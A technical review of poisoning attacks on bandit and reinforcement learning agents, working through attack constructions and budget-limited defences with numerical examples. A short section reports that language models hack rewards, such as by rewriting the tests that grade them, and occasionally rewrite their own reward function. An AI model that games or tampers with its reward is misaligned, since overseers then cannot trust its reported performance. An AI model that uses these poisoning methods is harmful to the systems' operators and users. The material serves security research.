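# Poisoning the feedback and the training data of learning agents

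## What a learning agent learns from, and what an attacker can change

Poisoning a machine learning system means deliberately corrupting what it learns from. Spam filters learn from messages that users have marked as spam, advertising software learns from clicks, and language models learn from web pages and from people's ratings of their answers. Someone who can alter this data can change how the system later behaves without breaking into it. In evasion, another well-studied attack, the attacker disguises an input so that an already trained system misjudges it, without changing what the system learned.

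*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, cites survey evidence that companies deploying machine learning worry about poisoning more than any other security threat. One of the real cases it covers is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn language from its users and that picked up offensive statements.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date research on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message would get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. Those were evasion attacks; the first poisoning attacks, also against security software, date from 2006. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a standard classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest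 margin. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s. Then they gave one more image the wrong label and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. In their example runs, adding that image to the training set raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a randomly chosen mislabelled image did. The training set was tiny, which gave each image unusual weight, and the attacker knew all of it. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular cue (the trigger) is present, followed in 2017.

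### The learning loop and the training pipeline

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly acts, observes a reward (a number it learns to increase over time), and updates the rule it uses to choose actions. To build an image classifier, developers usually collect data, fit a model to the data, and then deploy it. An attacker can interfere at several points in either process.

| Learning loop | What an attacker can alter | Training pipeline | What an attacker can alter |
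|---|---|---|---|
| Act: the agent picks an action | The action on its way to the environment | Collect: developers gather data | Stored examples and their labels |
| Observe: the agent receives a reward | The reward in transit, or the process that produces it | Fit: an algorithm adjusts the model to the data | The training code or the model's parameters |
| Update: the agent revises its rule | The stored record of past rewards | Deploy: people use the model | The inputs, including any saved for retraining |

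Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker can rarely access an existing training database but can often add to it. For example, malware detectors learn from samples collected by public repositories and decoy machines, and anyone can send a sample. If the attacker also controls the labels, flipping some of them may be enough to poison the model. If experts check the labels, the attacker can use a "clean-label" attack, which leaves the labels correct but changes the examples too slightly for a person to notice. A customer who hands the whole training job to an outside firm is even more exposed, because a dishonest firm can change anything and return only the finished model.

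An attacker can intervene in the loop between an agent and its environment. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who can override both the actions agents send to the environment and the rewards it returns. Those rewards are produced by what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward process. This typically includes a program that computes the reward, the sensors that feed the program and sometimes a way for the user to update the program.

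*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, reports that most published attacks on deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) target what the agent sees, and relatively few target its reward. But the reward drives every update, and the survey warns that small disturbances to it can lead an agent to behave very differently from what its designers intended, with damage that may take many steps to show.

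The feedback loop and the training data pipeline are often connected. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that poisoning can affect classifiers whose operators retrain them on data collected during use. Agents can also learn "offline", from a stored log of someone else's actions and rewards. An attacker who edits that log poisons the rewards and the training data at once.

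### Policies, rewards, regret and equilibrium

Everitt and colleagues use the running example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so three diamonds and one rock give a reward of 2. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "push the nearest diamond towards the goal area". The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designer had in mind. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and poisoning makes it differ from the intended reward.

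In a game, the corresponding number is a player's utility, a payoff that depends on the other players' actions as well as the player's own. In a Cournot market, for example, each firm chooses how much to produce. Its utility is its profit, which depends on the other firms' output because the price falls as total output rises.

Regret is how much less a learner earned than the best fixed choice would have earned. Over T rounds,

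Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ),

where rₜ(a) is the reward that action a would have brought in round t and aₜ is the action the learner took. Suppose one advertisement earns 0.6 cents each time it appears and another earns 0.5. A learner that shows the poorer one in 30 of 100 rounds earns 57 cents where it could have earned 60, a regret of 3.

A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average drops from 0.01 to 0.001. When an attacker corrupts the feedback, regret can be computed from either the clean rewards or the corrupted ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses the clean rewards, as they were before the attacker changed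 them. By that measure, a learner can have large regret even when the regret computed from the feedback it received is close to zero.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example. Each cell lists the row player's utility first and the column player's second.

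| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players choose action 1, each gets 3, and either would get only 2 by switching alone, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium. It is a dominant-strategy equilibrium, because action 1 is better for each player whatever the other does.

Now suppose an attacker adds 2 to whatever Row observes after playing action 2. Row then observes 4 or 2 for that action, compared with 3 or 1 for action 1, so it switches. Column still does best with action 1. The true payoffs fall from (3, 3) to (2, 1), although Row observes 4. The added 2 is a utility offset, which changes the utility Row observes but not the true utility.

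The same table shows why attacks on several learners need their own theory. An attacker who wants both players to choose action 1 doesn't need to change anything, because they will choose it anyway. But an attacker who treats Row as a lone learner and ignores Column's choices sees a log in which action 1 brought 3 and 1 while action 2 brought 2 and 0. Because the ranges overlap, this attacker unnecessarily alters at least one reward for each player.

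### Poisoning, tampering and hacking

An agent can end up with a high observed reward and a neglected task even when nobody attacks it. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, three different stories lead there:

- An outsider intercepts the reward and changes its value, so that rocks seem to earn points. This is reward poisoning. Di and Gu give click fraud and fake ratings in recommender systems as everyday cases.
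- The agent finds a way to rewrite the program that computes its reward, or to feed that program false information about what lies in the goal area. This is reward tampering.
- The designer wrote the program badly. Say it pays a point every time a diamond enters the goal area, and the agent pushes one diamond in and out all day. This is reward hacking: the agent exploits a flawed reward and alters nothing.

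Papers use the term "reward hacking" differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses it to cover both "reward gaming", where the agent exploits a badly specified reward, and reward tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses the broad sense. Its scale of reward hacking runs from padding an answer because longer answers score better to rewriting the tests that grade the work. Everitt and colleagues keep tampering separate from gaming.

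The narrow sense is more useful for thinking about defences. A better reward function would, in principle, correct the diamond-shuffling agent's behaviour, but it would not stop an agent from replacing the function or an outsider from changing the reward after the function has computed it.

Current language models show both reward hacking and reward tampering, neither of which needs an attacker. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models systematically hacked their rewards with no training on the tasks in question, reaching high observed reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. Tampering looks much rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that models that researchers had trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function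 in less than 1% of cases, and cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

"Hacking" usually refers to what a model does during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term "deployment-time specification gaming" for a finished model exploiting flaws in a task it is given. The model may have learned this habit by hacking during training.

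### Four questions about an attacker

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what they assume about the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For poisoning, these criteria can be reduced to four questions.

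An attacker may simply want to make the learner fail, for example by causing a road-sign reader to make as many mistakes as possible. It may want the learner to adopt a target policy, which is a particular behaviour such as always recommending one seller's products. Or it may want a backdoor, so that the sign reader fails only when a certain sticker is on the sign. The goal limits which methods the attacker can use. Cinà and colleagues observe that a dishonest training firm cannot deliver a model with visibly poor accuracy, because the customer will test it first. The firm could still deliver a backdoored model, because such a model can pass that test.

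In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the model's parameters. This is often unrealistic, but it shows the worst case. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a stand-in model on it and design the attack against that model, hoping it will also work on the real one. In the survey by Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks without full knowledge work this way.

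Attacks differ in when the attacker must be present. Someone who adds bad examples to a dataset can leave before training starts, but someone who alters live rewards must stay at least as long as the learned policy might still change. A backdoor attack requires both poisoned training data and a trigger when the trained system is used. In a language model, one person can plant the documents before the developer collects them, but someone must later type the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

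When an attacker alters stored data, its budget is usually measured as the number of altered examples or their share of the dataset. Ten bad images are 10% of a set of 100 but 0.001% of a set of a million. When an attacker alters live rewards, the budget is normally the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* evaluates a long-running attack by how fast the attacker's cost and loss grow, where the loss is how far the result falls short of the attacker's aim. An attack succeeds if its total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and it is also efficient if its total cost does. The offset of 2 in the payoff table is not efficient, because the attacker has to apply it every time Row plays action 2, which is soon every round, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

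### Strong and weak corruption

When the attacker chooses the offset also greatly affects what a learner can withstand. Under strong corruption, the attacker chooses it after seeing the learner's action. Under weak corruption, the attacker must commit to an offset for every possible action before the learner acts. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), an early treatment, used the weak version in the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward.

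Seeing the action before attacking helps because many bandit algorithms compensate for the rewards they don't observe by scaling up the ones they do. Suppose the learner picks a certain action with probability 1/100. When it picks that action, it multiplies the reward by 100 so that its estimates are right on average. A strong attacker can wait for such a round, add 1 to the reward and shift the estimate by 100. A weak attacker has to use its unit of budget before it knows whether the learner will pick that action, so the multiplier applies only one time in a hundred and the expected shift is 1.

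Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the distinction can equally be expressed as two ways of measuring corruption. In both, the attacker chooses an offset cₜ(a) for every action a in advance. The strong measure adds up the sizes of the offsets on the actions taken, C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|. The weak measure adds up the size of the largest offset in each round, C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|. If the attacker plans an offset of 1 on a single action in each of 1,000 rounds and the learner picks that action ten times, C is 10 and C∞ is 1,000.

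They work with linear bandits, where d numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner does not know. When those weights stay fixed, the best achievable regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

d√T + dC under the strong measure, and d√T + √d·C∞ under the weak one.

With d = 100, each unit of strong corruption can lose the learner on the order of 100 units of reward, and each unit of weak corruption about 10. Di and Gu proved that the strong-corruption rate also holds when an adversary changes the hidden weights from round to round, but their method takes too much computation to be practical for general sets of actions.

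The learner gets the milder rate only if it randomises. An attacker who knows a deterministic algorithm can predict its next action, so having to commit first does not limit the attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm incurs the full factor of d. Both sets of guarantees also assume that the learner knows the attacker's budget, or an upper bound on it, before play begins.

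For agents that act over many steps, *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes an adversary that must choose its corruption before seeing the learner's current action from one that can choose afterwards, and predicts larger regret against the second.

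## Lowering the rewards of a bandit algorithm

A news website chooses an article to show each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that article. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each action, or arm, gives random rewards around a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to try every arm often enough to estimate its average, but it gets the most reward by choosing the best arm in nearly every round. Companies use bandit algorithms to pick articles and advertisements, and the algorithms can also assign patients to treatments in a clinical trial.

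One of the most popular algorithms is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. The learner first pulls each arm once. From then on, in round t, it computes an index for every arm i,

index(i) = average observed reward of i + √(2 log t / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of times it has pulled arm i, and it pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and creeps up while the learner neglects it, so even a poor arm gets an occasional pull.

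Suppose one arm pays 0.8 on average and another pays 0.5. The learner mostly stops returning to the poorer arm once that arm's bonus falls below the gap Δ between the two averages. Setting the bonus equal to Δ at the end of T rounds gives

N ≈ 2 log T / Δ².

Over a million rounds, log T (the natural logarithm) is about 13.8. With a gap of 0.3, the learner pulls the poorer arm about 307 times, so its regret is about 92 out of a possible reward of 800,000.

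### Paying only for disobedience

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies strong corruption by an attacker placed between a bandit algorithm and its rewards. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, and may then subtract an offset before the learner observes the reward. The attacker picks an inferior arm as its target and wants the learner to pull it in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

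The attacker lowers the reward only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and by enough to make that arm look worse than the target. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, so it learns to favor the target. Over T rounds, a good algorithm pulls arms that look inferior only about log T times. The attacker therefore has to act only about log T times, and the total amount by which it lowers rewards grows at the same rate.

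The attack keeps the total change to the rewards small because it leaves the target's rewards unaltered. Raising the target's rewards instead, say from 0.5 to 0.9, would require a total change of nearly 400,000 over a million rounds.

The attacker should push the better arm's average reward well below the target arm's 0.5. If the attacker lowers it only to 0.4, the learner takes a long time to tell the two arms apart, and the attacker has to alter the reward on every pull of the better arm in the meantime.

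| Better arm appears to pay | Gap below the target | Pulls of the better arm | Offset per pull | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2,763 | 0.4 | 1,105 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 307 | 0.6 | 184 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 111 | 0.8 | 88 |

Lowering the arm's reward to 0 doubles the offset per pull but divides the number of pulls by 25. With offsets totaling 88, the attacker gets the learner to choose the wrong arm in almost all of the million rounds, which reduces the learner's total reward by about 300,000.

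The 2 in the formula comes from the 2 in the bonus, which differs between versions of UCB. Jun and colleagues use a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N), where σ measures how noisy the rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be set to 1/2, which changes the 2 to 2.25 and the attack costs to about 1,240 and 100. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses √(8 log t / N), which changes the 2 to 8 and so quadruples the original attack costs. With all three bonuses, the attack cost of pushing the arm to 0 is 12.5 times lower than that of pushing it to 0.4.

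### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker who knew the true averages could compute the right offsets in advance, but one who guesses a constant offset might fail. If it subtracts 0.2 from each of the better arm's rewards, that arm still appears to average 0.6, so the learner keeps pulling it. The attacker then subtracts a total of about 200,000 over the million rounds without changing the learner's choice.

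In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees the true rewards before altering them, so it can estimate the arms' averages as the learner plays instead of guessing them. After each pull of a non-target arm, it subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's observed average below the target's by a margin that covers the error in its estimates.

They simulated this attack on two algorithms. The first, ε-greedy, usually pulls the arm with the best average reward so far but sometimes picks one at random, here with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, it pulled the inferior target arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. UCB did even worse, pulling the target arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 pulls without it.

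Two pulls are far fewer than the logarithm suggests because these attackers could make rewards as low as they liked. In the example, after a single pull of the better arm, its bonus can never exceed √(2 × 13.8), or about 5.3. Lowering that one reward by about 5.6 therefore keeps the arm's index below 0.5 for the whole million rounds. This attack requires knowing how long the learner will play. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) removes that requirement with offsets that grow quickly from one pull to the next. The total reduction in rewards grows only like √(log T), and Zuo proved that no attack on UCB can do much better.

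The trick doesn't work on ε-greedy, which explores at random regardless of what it has observed. It will still pull the better arm on the order of log T times, and the attacker has to keep the average of all those rewards down. Zuo concludes that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy.

A reward of −4.8 would be conspicuous on a website that counts clicks. Rangi and colleagues require every observed reward to stay between 0 and 1. Their attacker replaces the reward of every non-target arm with 0, and needs to know neither the averages nor the algorithm. Against K arms and a learner with logarithmic regret, the expected total change to the rewards is on the order of (K − 1) log T / μ², where μ is the target's true average. The attacker must therefore change many rewards to promote a very poor arm. If the target's average is 0.05, the gap after zeroing is also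 0.05, and UCB pulls the better arm about 11,000 times before it settles on the target. If the target's reward is always 0, zeroing the other arms only produces a tie.

They also proved that when rewards are bounded, no attacker can defeat UCB with total corruption below the order of log T. For large enough t, UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives, and an attacker who can corrupt only a vanishing share of those pulls cannot make a good arm look bad for long.

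Attacks that change the rewards only slightly in total can still be easy to detect. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* introduced a detection mechanism in 2024 and found that it easily caught the earlier attacks on ε-greedy and on UCB1, the standard form of UCB. The zeroing attack would be harder to detect from the rewards alone, because an arm that always returns 0 under attack looks the same as a worthless arm.

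### Why fast learners are cheap to mislead

The zeroing attack works because the learner observes exactly what it would observe in a problem without an attacker whose arms give rewards of 0.5 and 0. An algorithm that does well in that problem must quickly learn to mostly stop pulling the second arm. Under attack, the second arm is really the best one, but the algorithm will abandon it just as quickly. After that, the attacker has to alter rewards only on the rare occasions when the learner tries the arm again.

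*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) shows how to attack a learner by lowering its rewards without knowing its algorithm. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker estimates how much higher that arm's average reward is than the target's, then subtracts that amount plus a margin for error from the reward. If the algorithm has logarithmic regret, the attack succeeds with high probability, and the total amount subtracted also grows logarithmically. The paper describes this as the first proof that every good algorithm for bandits with fixed average rewards is vulnerable to such an attack.

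They also considered a website that shows articles all day and updates its algorithm at night. Before the update, the attacker edits the day's log, using the changes with the smallest sum of squares that make the updated algorithm choose the target. For algorithms that compare averages, such as UCB and ε-greedy, Liu and Shroff showed that finding these changes is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. Here the attacker can also raise the target's recorded rewards without having to keep raising them in every later round, because the log has a fixed length.

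Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, build on earlier results to state a general rule. If an algorithm has regret R when nobody attacks it, then some attack with a budget on the order of R can make its regret grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds. A learner that settles faster can therefore be misled with a smaller budget. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, a budget of about 14 is enough against an algorithm whose regret grows like log T, and about 1,000 is enough against one whose regret grows like √T. Learners in games face a similar trade-off between speed and robustness.

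When an algorithm learns more slowly, an attacker must change the rewards more, but the total change needed stays small relative to the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) covers algorithms designed for rewards with no fixed average, which are more cautious than UCB. It proves that an attacker can steer any no-regret bandit algorithm to a target arm in nearly every round, with a total change to the rewards that grows sublinearly in the number of rounds. Exceptions depend on the problem rather than the algorithm. When actions share features, an attacker may be unable to lower the rewards of every other action without also changing the target's apparent reward. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a convex test for this.

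### Defences that assume a limited budget

If an attacker can change the rewards by at most C in total, the average of n rewards can shift by at most C/n. A learner can allow for this by adding C/n to its margin of error for each arm, where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. With C = 100, the extra margin is 1 after 100 pulls, which is too wide to be useful, but only 0.1 after 1,000.

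Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced this defence in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. They started from an algorithm that pulls all arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly below another's. Without the defence, an attacker who corrupts the first few rounds can make the algorithm drop the best arm. With the wider margins, the algorithm keeps the best arm with high probability.

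Their analysis covered only weak corruption. Wang, Zuo and colleagues showed that it also works against strong corruption, with regret on the order of

Σ log T / Δᵢ + KC,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is each arm's gap. They also proved that the KC term is unavoidable. An attacker can make all K arms look alike by lowering the best arm's rewards, and it pays only when the learner pulls that arm, which is about one round in K. A budget of C therefore lasts for about KC rounds. Under weak corruption the attacker would have to pay in every round, and the same budget would last for only about C.

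The drawback is that the learner must know C, or at least an upper bound on it, and its caution increases regret even when nobody attacks. For weak corruption, Lykouris and colleagues avoid this drawback by running a fast, fragile copy of the algorithm alongside a slow one that the learner consults in only one round out of C. Because the attacker can't tell which rounds those will be, the slow copy receives only about 1 unit of corruption on average. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. If C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies, each consulted half as often as the one before, and at least one of them will be slow enough. This protection can greatly increase regret, because C multiplies the normal regret instead of adding to it.

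*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduced BARBAR, an algorithm for which corruption adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. It still doesn't need to know C, the total amount of corruption. BARBAR never drops an arm. It works in epochs and sets how often to pull each arm by how far that arm seemed to fall short of the best one in the previous epoch. An arm that seemed 0.5 worse than the best gets 1/25 as many pulls as one that seemed 0.1 worse. Because every arm still gets some pulls, a good arm can recover after the attacker has lowered its rewards.

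BARBAR's regret contains log²T, a factor of log T more than UCB's. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the extra factor using SAMBA, an existing algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts the probabilities slightly after every reward. Each corrupted reward shifts the probabilities once, and the learner recovers in a number of rounds proportional to the shift. However, the corruption term in their guarantee is C/Δ, which is worse than C when the arms' mean rewards are close, and the step size must be below a limit that depends on Δ, which the learner doesn't normally know.

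All the guarantees for an unknown C so far rely on random choices, so they don't hold under strong corruption. For that case, Wang, Zuo and colleagues divide the game into phases and assume a different budget in each. Their algorithm's regret bound is on the order of √(KT) + KC², which guarantees nothing once C reaches about √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds.

For two arms, leaving out constants, the guarantees compare as follows.

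| Defence | Attacker acts | Learner knows C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) | After seeing the arm | Yes | log T/Δ + C |
| Many copies (Lykouris and colleagues) | Before the draw | No | (1 + C) log²T/Δ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Before the draw | No | log²T/Δ + C |
| SAMBA (Liu, Wang and Fang) | Before the draw | No | (log T + C)/Δ |
| Phases (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) | After seeing the arm | No | √T + C², up to logarithms |

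The last row can't be improved to something like log T + C². Such an algorithm would have regret of about log T without an attack, so by the general rule an attack with a budget of about log T would make its regret proportional to T. But the guarantee would limit regret under that attack to about log²T, a contradiction. A learner that doesn't know the budget of a strong attacker therefore has to accept more than logarithmic regret when it isn't attacked to get any such protection.

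Knowing the budget C also matters in linear bandits. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gave early guarantees against an attacker who knows the hidden weights and sees the noise in each reward. Rangi and colleagues report that its guarantee for an unknown budget contains a C² term and holds only under restrictive conditions, such as a small enough C. Di and Gu's algorithm, which needs to know C, gives each action a "radius" that controls how sensitive its estimate is to corruption, so a strong attacker can't magnify its offsets through rarely chosen actions. With K actions and d features, the regret is about √(dT log K) + dC. When the actions share no features, d is about K, and the corruption term is the familiar KC.

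### Checking a few rewards

None of these algorithms helps if the attacker can alter every reward. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner obtain the uncorrupted reward in any round, for example over a secure channel or by auditing the record, but each check takes considerable resources.

Their simplest scheme, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while the learner explores. Once the learner is confident which arm is best, it pulls only that arm and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing useful left to change. Regret stays logarithmic however much the attacker alters the rewards. The number of checks is on the order of log T/Δ² for each inferior arm. If the best arm averages 0.8 and an inferior arm averages 0.5, that is about 150 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constants. Rangi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep logarithmic regret if its number of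 checks grows more slowly than log T. A second scheme, Secure-UCB, achieves the same rates without a separate exploration phase, which in Secure-ETC has a small chance of lasting until the end.

A fixed number of checks is much less effective. With B checks and an attacker who has no budget limit, every algorithm has regret of at least order T√(K/B) on some problem. This is consistent with the logarithmic result, because the number of checks needed there depends on the gap Δ between the arms. If two arms differ by only 0.001, log T/Δ² is nearly 14 million, more than the number of rounds.

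Verification can cap the damage when the attacker's budget and the learner's checks are both limited. Secure-BARBAR uses its B checks to build a trusted estimate for each arm, then limits how far unverified rewards can move its estimate from the trusted one. Against weak corruption, the attack adds regret of roughly the smaller of C, the attacker's budget, and T/√B, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the attacker gains little from a budget above about 10,000. Rangi and colleagues could extend this result to strong corruption only when the learner knows C.

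The guarantees limit regret, but they don't rule out attacks by someone who wants to promote a product and may not care how much the learner loses. If the target arm's reward is only 0.0001 below the best arm's, the learner can choose the target in all of a million rounds and have a regret of just 100, well within what most of these algorithms allow. In 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* listed defence against an attacker with this goal as an open problem.

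## Rewriting rewards for an agent that plans over many steps

A bandit algorithm's choices affect only its immediate rewards, but a walking robot's choices also affect where it will be a moment later, and therefore which rewards it can still get. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Rewards and next states may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

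An agent in an MDP has to weigh immediate rewards against later ones. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a certain policy. If the task has no fixed end, the agent discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The Q-values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

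where R(s, a) is the average reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. In each state, the best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a world with two states. In either state, the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1, or move to the other state, which gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always stays collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that moves once and then always stays collects 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the Q-value of moving is 9.

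| | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Rewards swapped | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All rewards lowered by 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Swapping the rewards makes the agent move all the time. Lowering every reward by 1 changes the rewards by the same total amount, but the agent still stays. An attacker therefore has to work out how its changes affect the Q-values.

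The trick that works on bandit algorithms also works against an agent that learns as it acts, and it changes the rewards less than swapping them does. The attacker leaves the reward for moving at 0 and lowers the reward for staying to −0.5. Always moving then gives a total reward of 0, and staying looks worse.

### Making a robot run backwards

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues worked out when this trick succeeds against an agent that plans ahead. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the learner observes it. One of their test cases is Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that normally learns to run forwards as fast as it can. The attacker wants it to run backwards. The researchers obtained a target policy by training an agent in a modified simulation that rewarded running backwards, and kept only its policy.

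A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the learner can't store a separate Q-value for every state. The theory therefore uses a linear MDP. As in a linear bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of d features, but the features φ(s, a) depend on the state as well as the action. The reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θₕ, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features, so the Q-values are too. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, without discounting.

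The attacker looks for false reward weights θ† that make the target policy π† better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin ε:

maximise ε, subject to

- **Margin:** Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π†(s)
- **No change on the path:** φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ
- **Size limit:** ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Here Q† denotes the Q-values under the false rewards. The margin condition requires the target action to be the best at every step, in every state that the target policy can reach. Q-values include later rewards, so another action with a low immediate reward can still violate the condition if it leads to valuable states.

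The next condition keeps the true reward whenever the learner takes the target action in a state that the target policy reaches, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows that policy. In states that the target policy never reaches, the attacker may change the reward for any action. The size limit keeps the false weights within the range that the model allows for true ones. Without it, the attacker could increase a positive margin indefinitely by making the penalties larger.

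The Q-values here are for an agent that follows the target policy after its first action, so they are linear in the false weights. Every condition is therefore linear or convex quadratic, and standard software can find the largest margin, ε\*. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that the attacker can impose the target policy on any no-regret learner at sublinear cost if and only if ε\* is positive.

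### Why the sign of the margin matters

If ε\* is positive, the attacker reports rewards computed from the false weights whenever the learner leaves the target's path. The learner then observes an ordinary linear MDP in which the target policy is best. Each episode in which it deviates adds at least ε\* to its regret, measured by the false rewards, so the number of such episodes is at most the regret divided by ε\*. Suppose the regret is 1,000 after a million episodes. With ε\* = 0.1, the learner deviates in at most 10,000 episodes, or 1% of them. With ε\* = 0.01, it could deviate in up to 100,000. The attacker changes at most H rewards in each of those episodes, by a bounded amount, so the total change to the rewards grows sublinearly with the number of episodes whenever the regret does.

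If ε\* is negative, at least one no-regret learner resists every attack of sublinear cost. The learner in the proof is a version of LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by least squares and, like UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a sublinear attack made this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The learner would visit each state on the target's path a number of times proportional to T. The attacker's total changes would be too small to shift the average rewards there, so the learner's estimates for the path would approach the true values. Since the learner would still be choosing the target actions, their estimated Q-values would be at least as high as those of the alternatives. The estimates would then give a solution to the program with a margin of zero or more, which contradicts a negative ε\*.

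If ε\* is exactly zero, the attacker can at best make the target policy tie for best. The attack then fails, because success is defined as making the target policy strictly best.

Other learners may still be vulnerable when ε\* is negative. An environment counts as attackable only if the attacker can succeed against all no-regret learners, so the proof needs just one that resists. Unlike standard LSVI-UCB, the version in the proof penalises large weights more heavily as time passes, which keeps its estimates within the size limit. This change raises the regret bound from √T to about T^(3/4).

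### Targets that resist attack

Some targets are unreachable because of how the actions' features are related. Suppose actions a and b have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target action has their average, (½, ½). In a linear MDP, the target action's reward and its chances of reaching each next state then lie halfway between those of a and b. Its Q-value is therefore always the average of theirs, which can't be higher than both. No linear reward can make the target strictly best, so ε\* is at most zero.

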